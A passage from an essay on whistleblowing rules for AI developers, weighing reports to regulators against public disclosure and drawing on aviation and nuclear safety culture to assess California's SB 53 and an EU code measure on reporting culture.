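For confidential reports to a regulator, the advocates have the better argument. A mistaken report takes up some officials' time, but failing to send a well-founded one could lead to far more harm. The argument is weaker for disclosures to the public, because nobody can take back a published secret. The EU allows public disclosures mainly when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends on having an authority that can understand a technical report quickly.

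### Can a legal duty create a culture?

Aviation is a somewhat encouraging example. The FAA's promise of limited immunity gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes, and they now file reports in large numbers, though nobody had to change their values first. This fits Reason's view that new practices can lead to new ways of thinking.

Nuclear power is a less encouraging example. In 1996, the US regulator said that staff should feel free to raise concerns. Six years later, workers found a hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant. Staff there had recorded many of the warning signs but had stopped seeing them as important, a problem that a ban on retaliation does not address.

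The law mostly reduces what the engineer stands to lose by speaking up, and does less to raise the chance that anyone listens. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors, which may help a little, but it doesn't require the company to rerun a test or delay a launch while it investigates. A company could acknowledge her report, update her monthly, inform the board and still release the untested model.

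Measure 8.3 goes further by treating culture as something a company should be able to demonstrate. Managers may then work on the evidence instead of the culture, for example by reminding staff just before an anonymous survey how much depends on the results. The AI Office could reduce this risk by having an outsider run the survey, and by asking for figures such as the share of concerns the company answered before making the decision they were about.

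From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees send in. A low count will be as hard to interpret as a hospital's error count, especially if few staff know that they can report to the attorney general.
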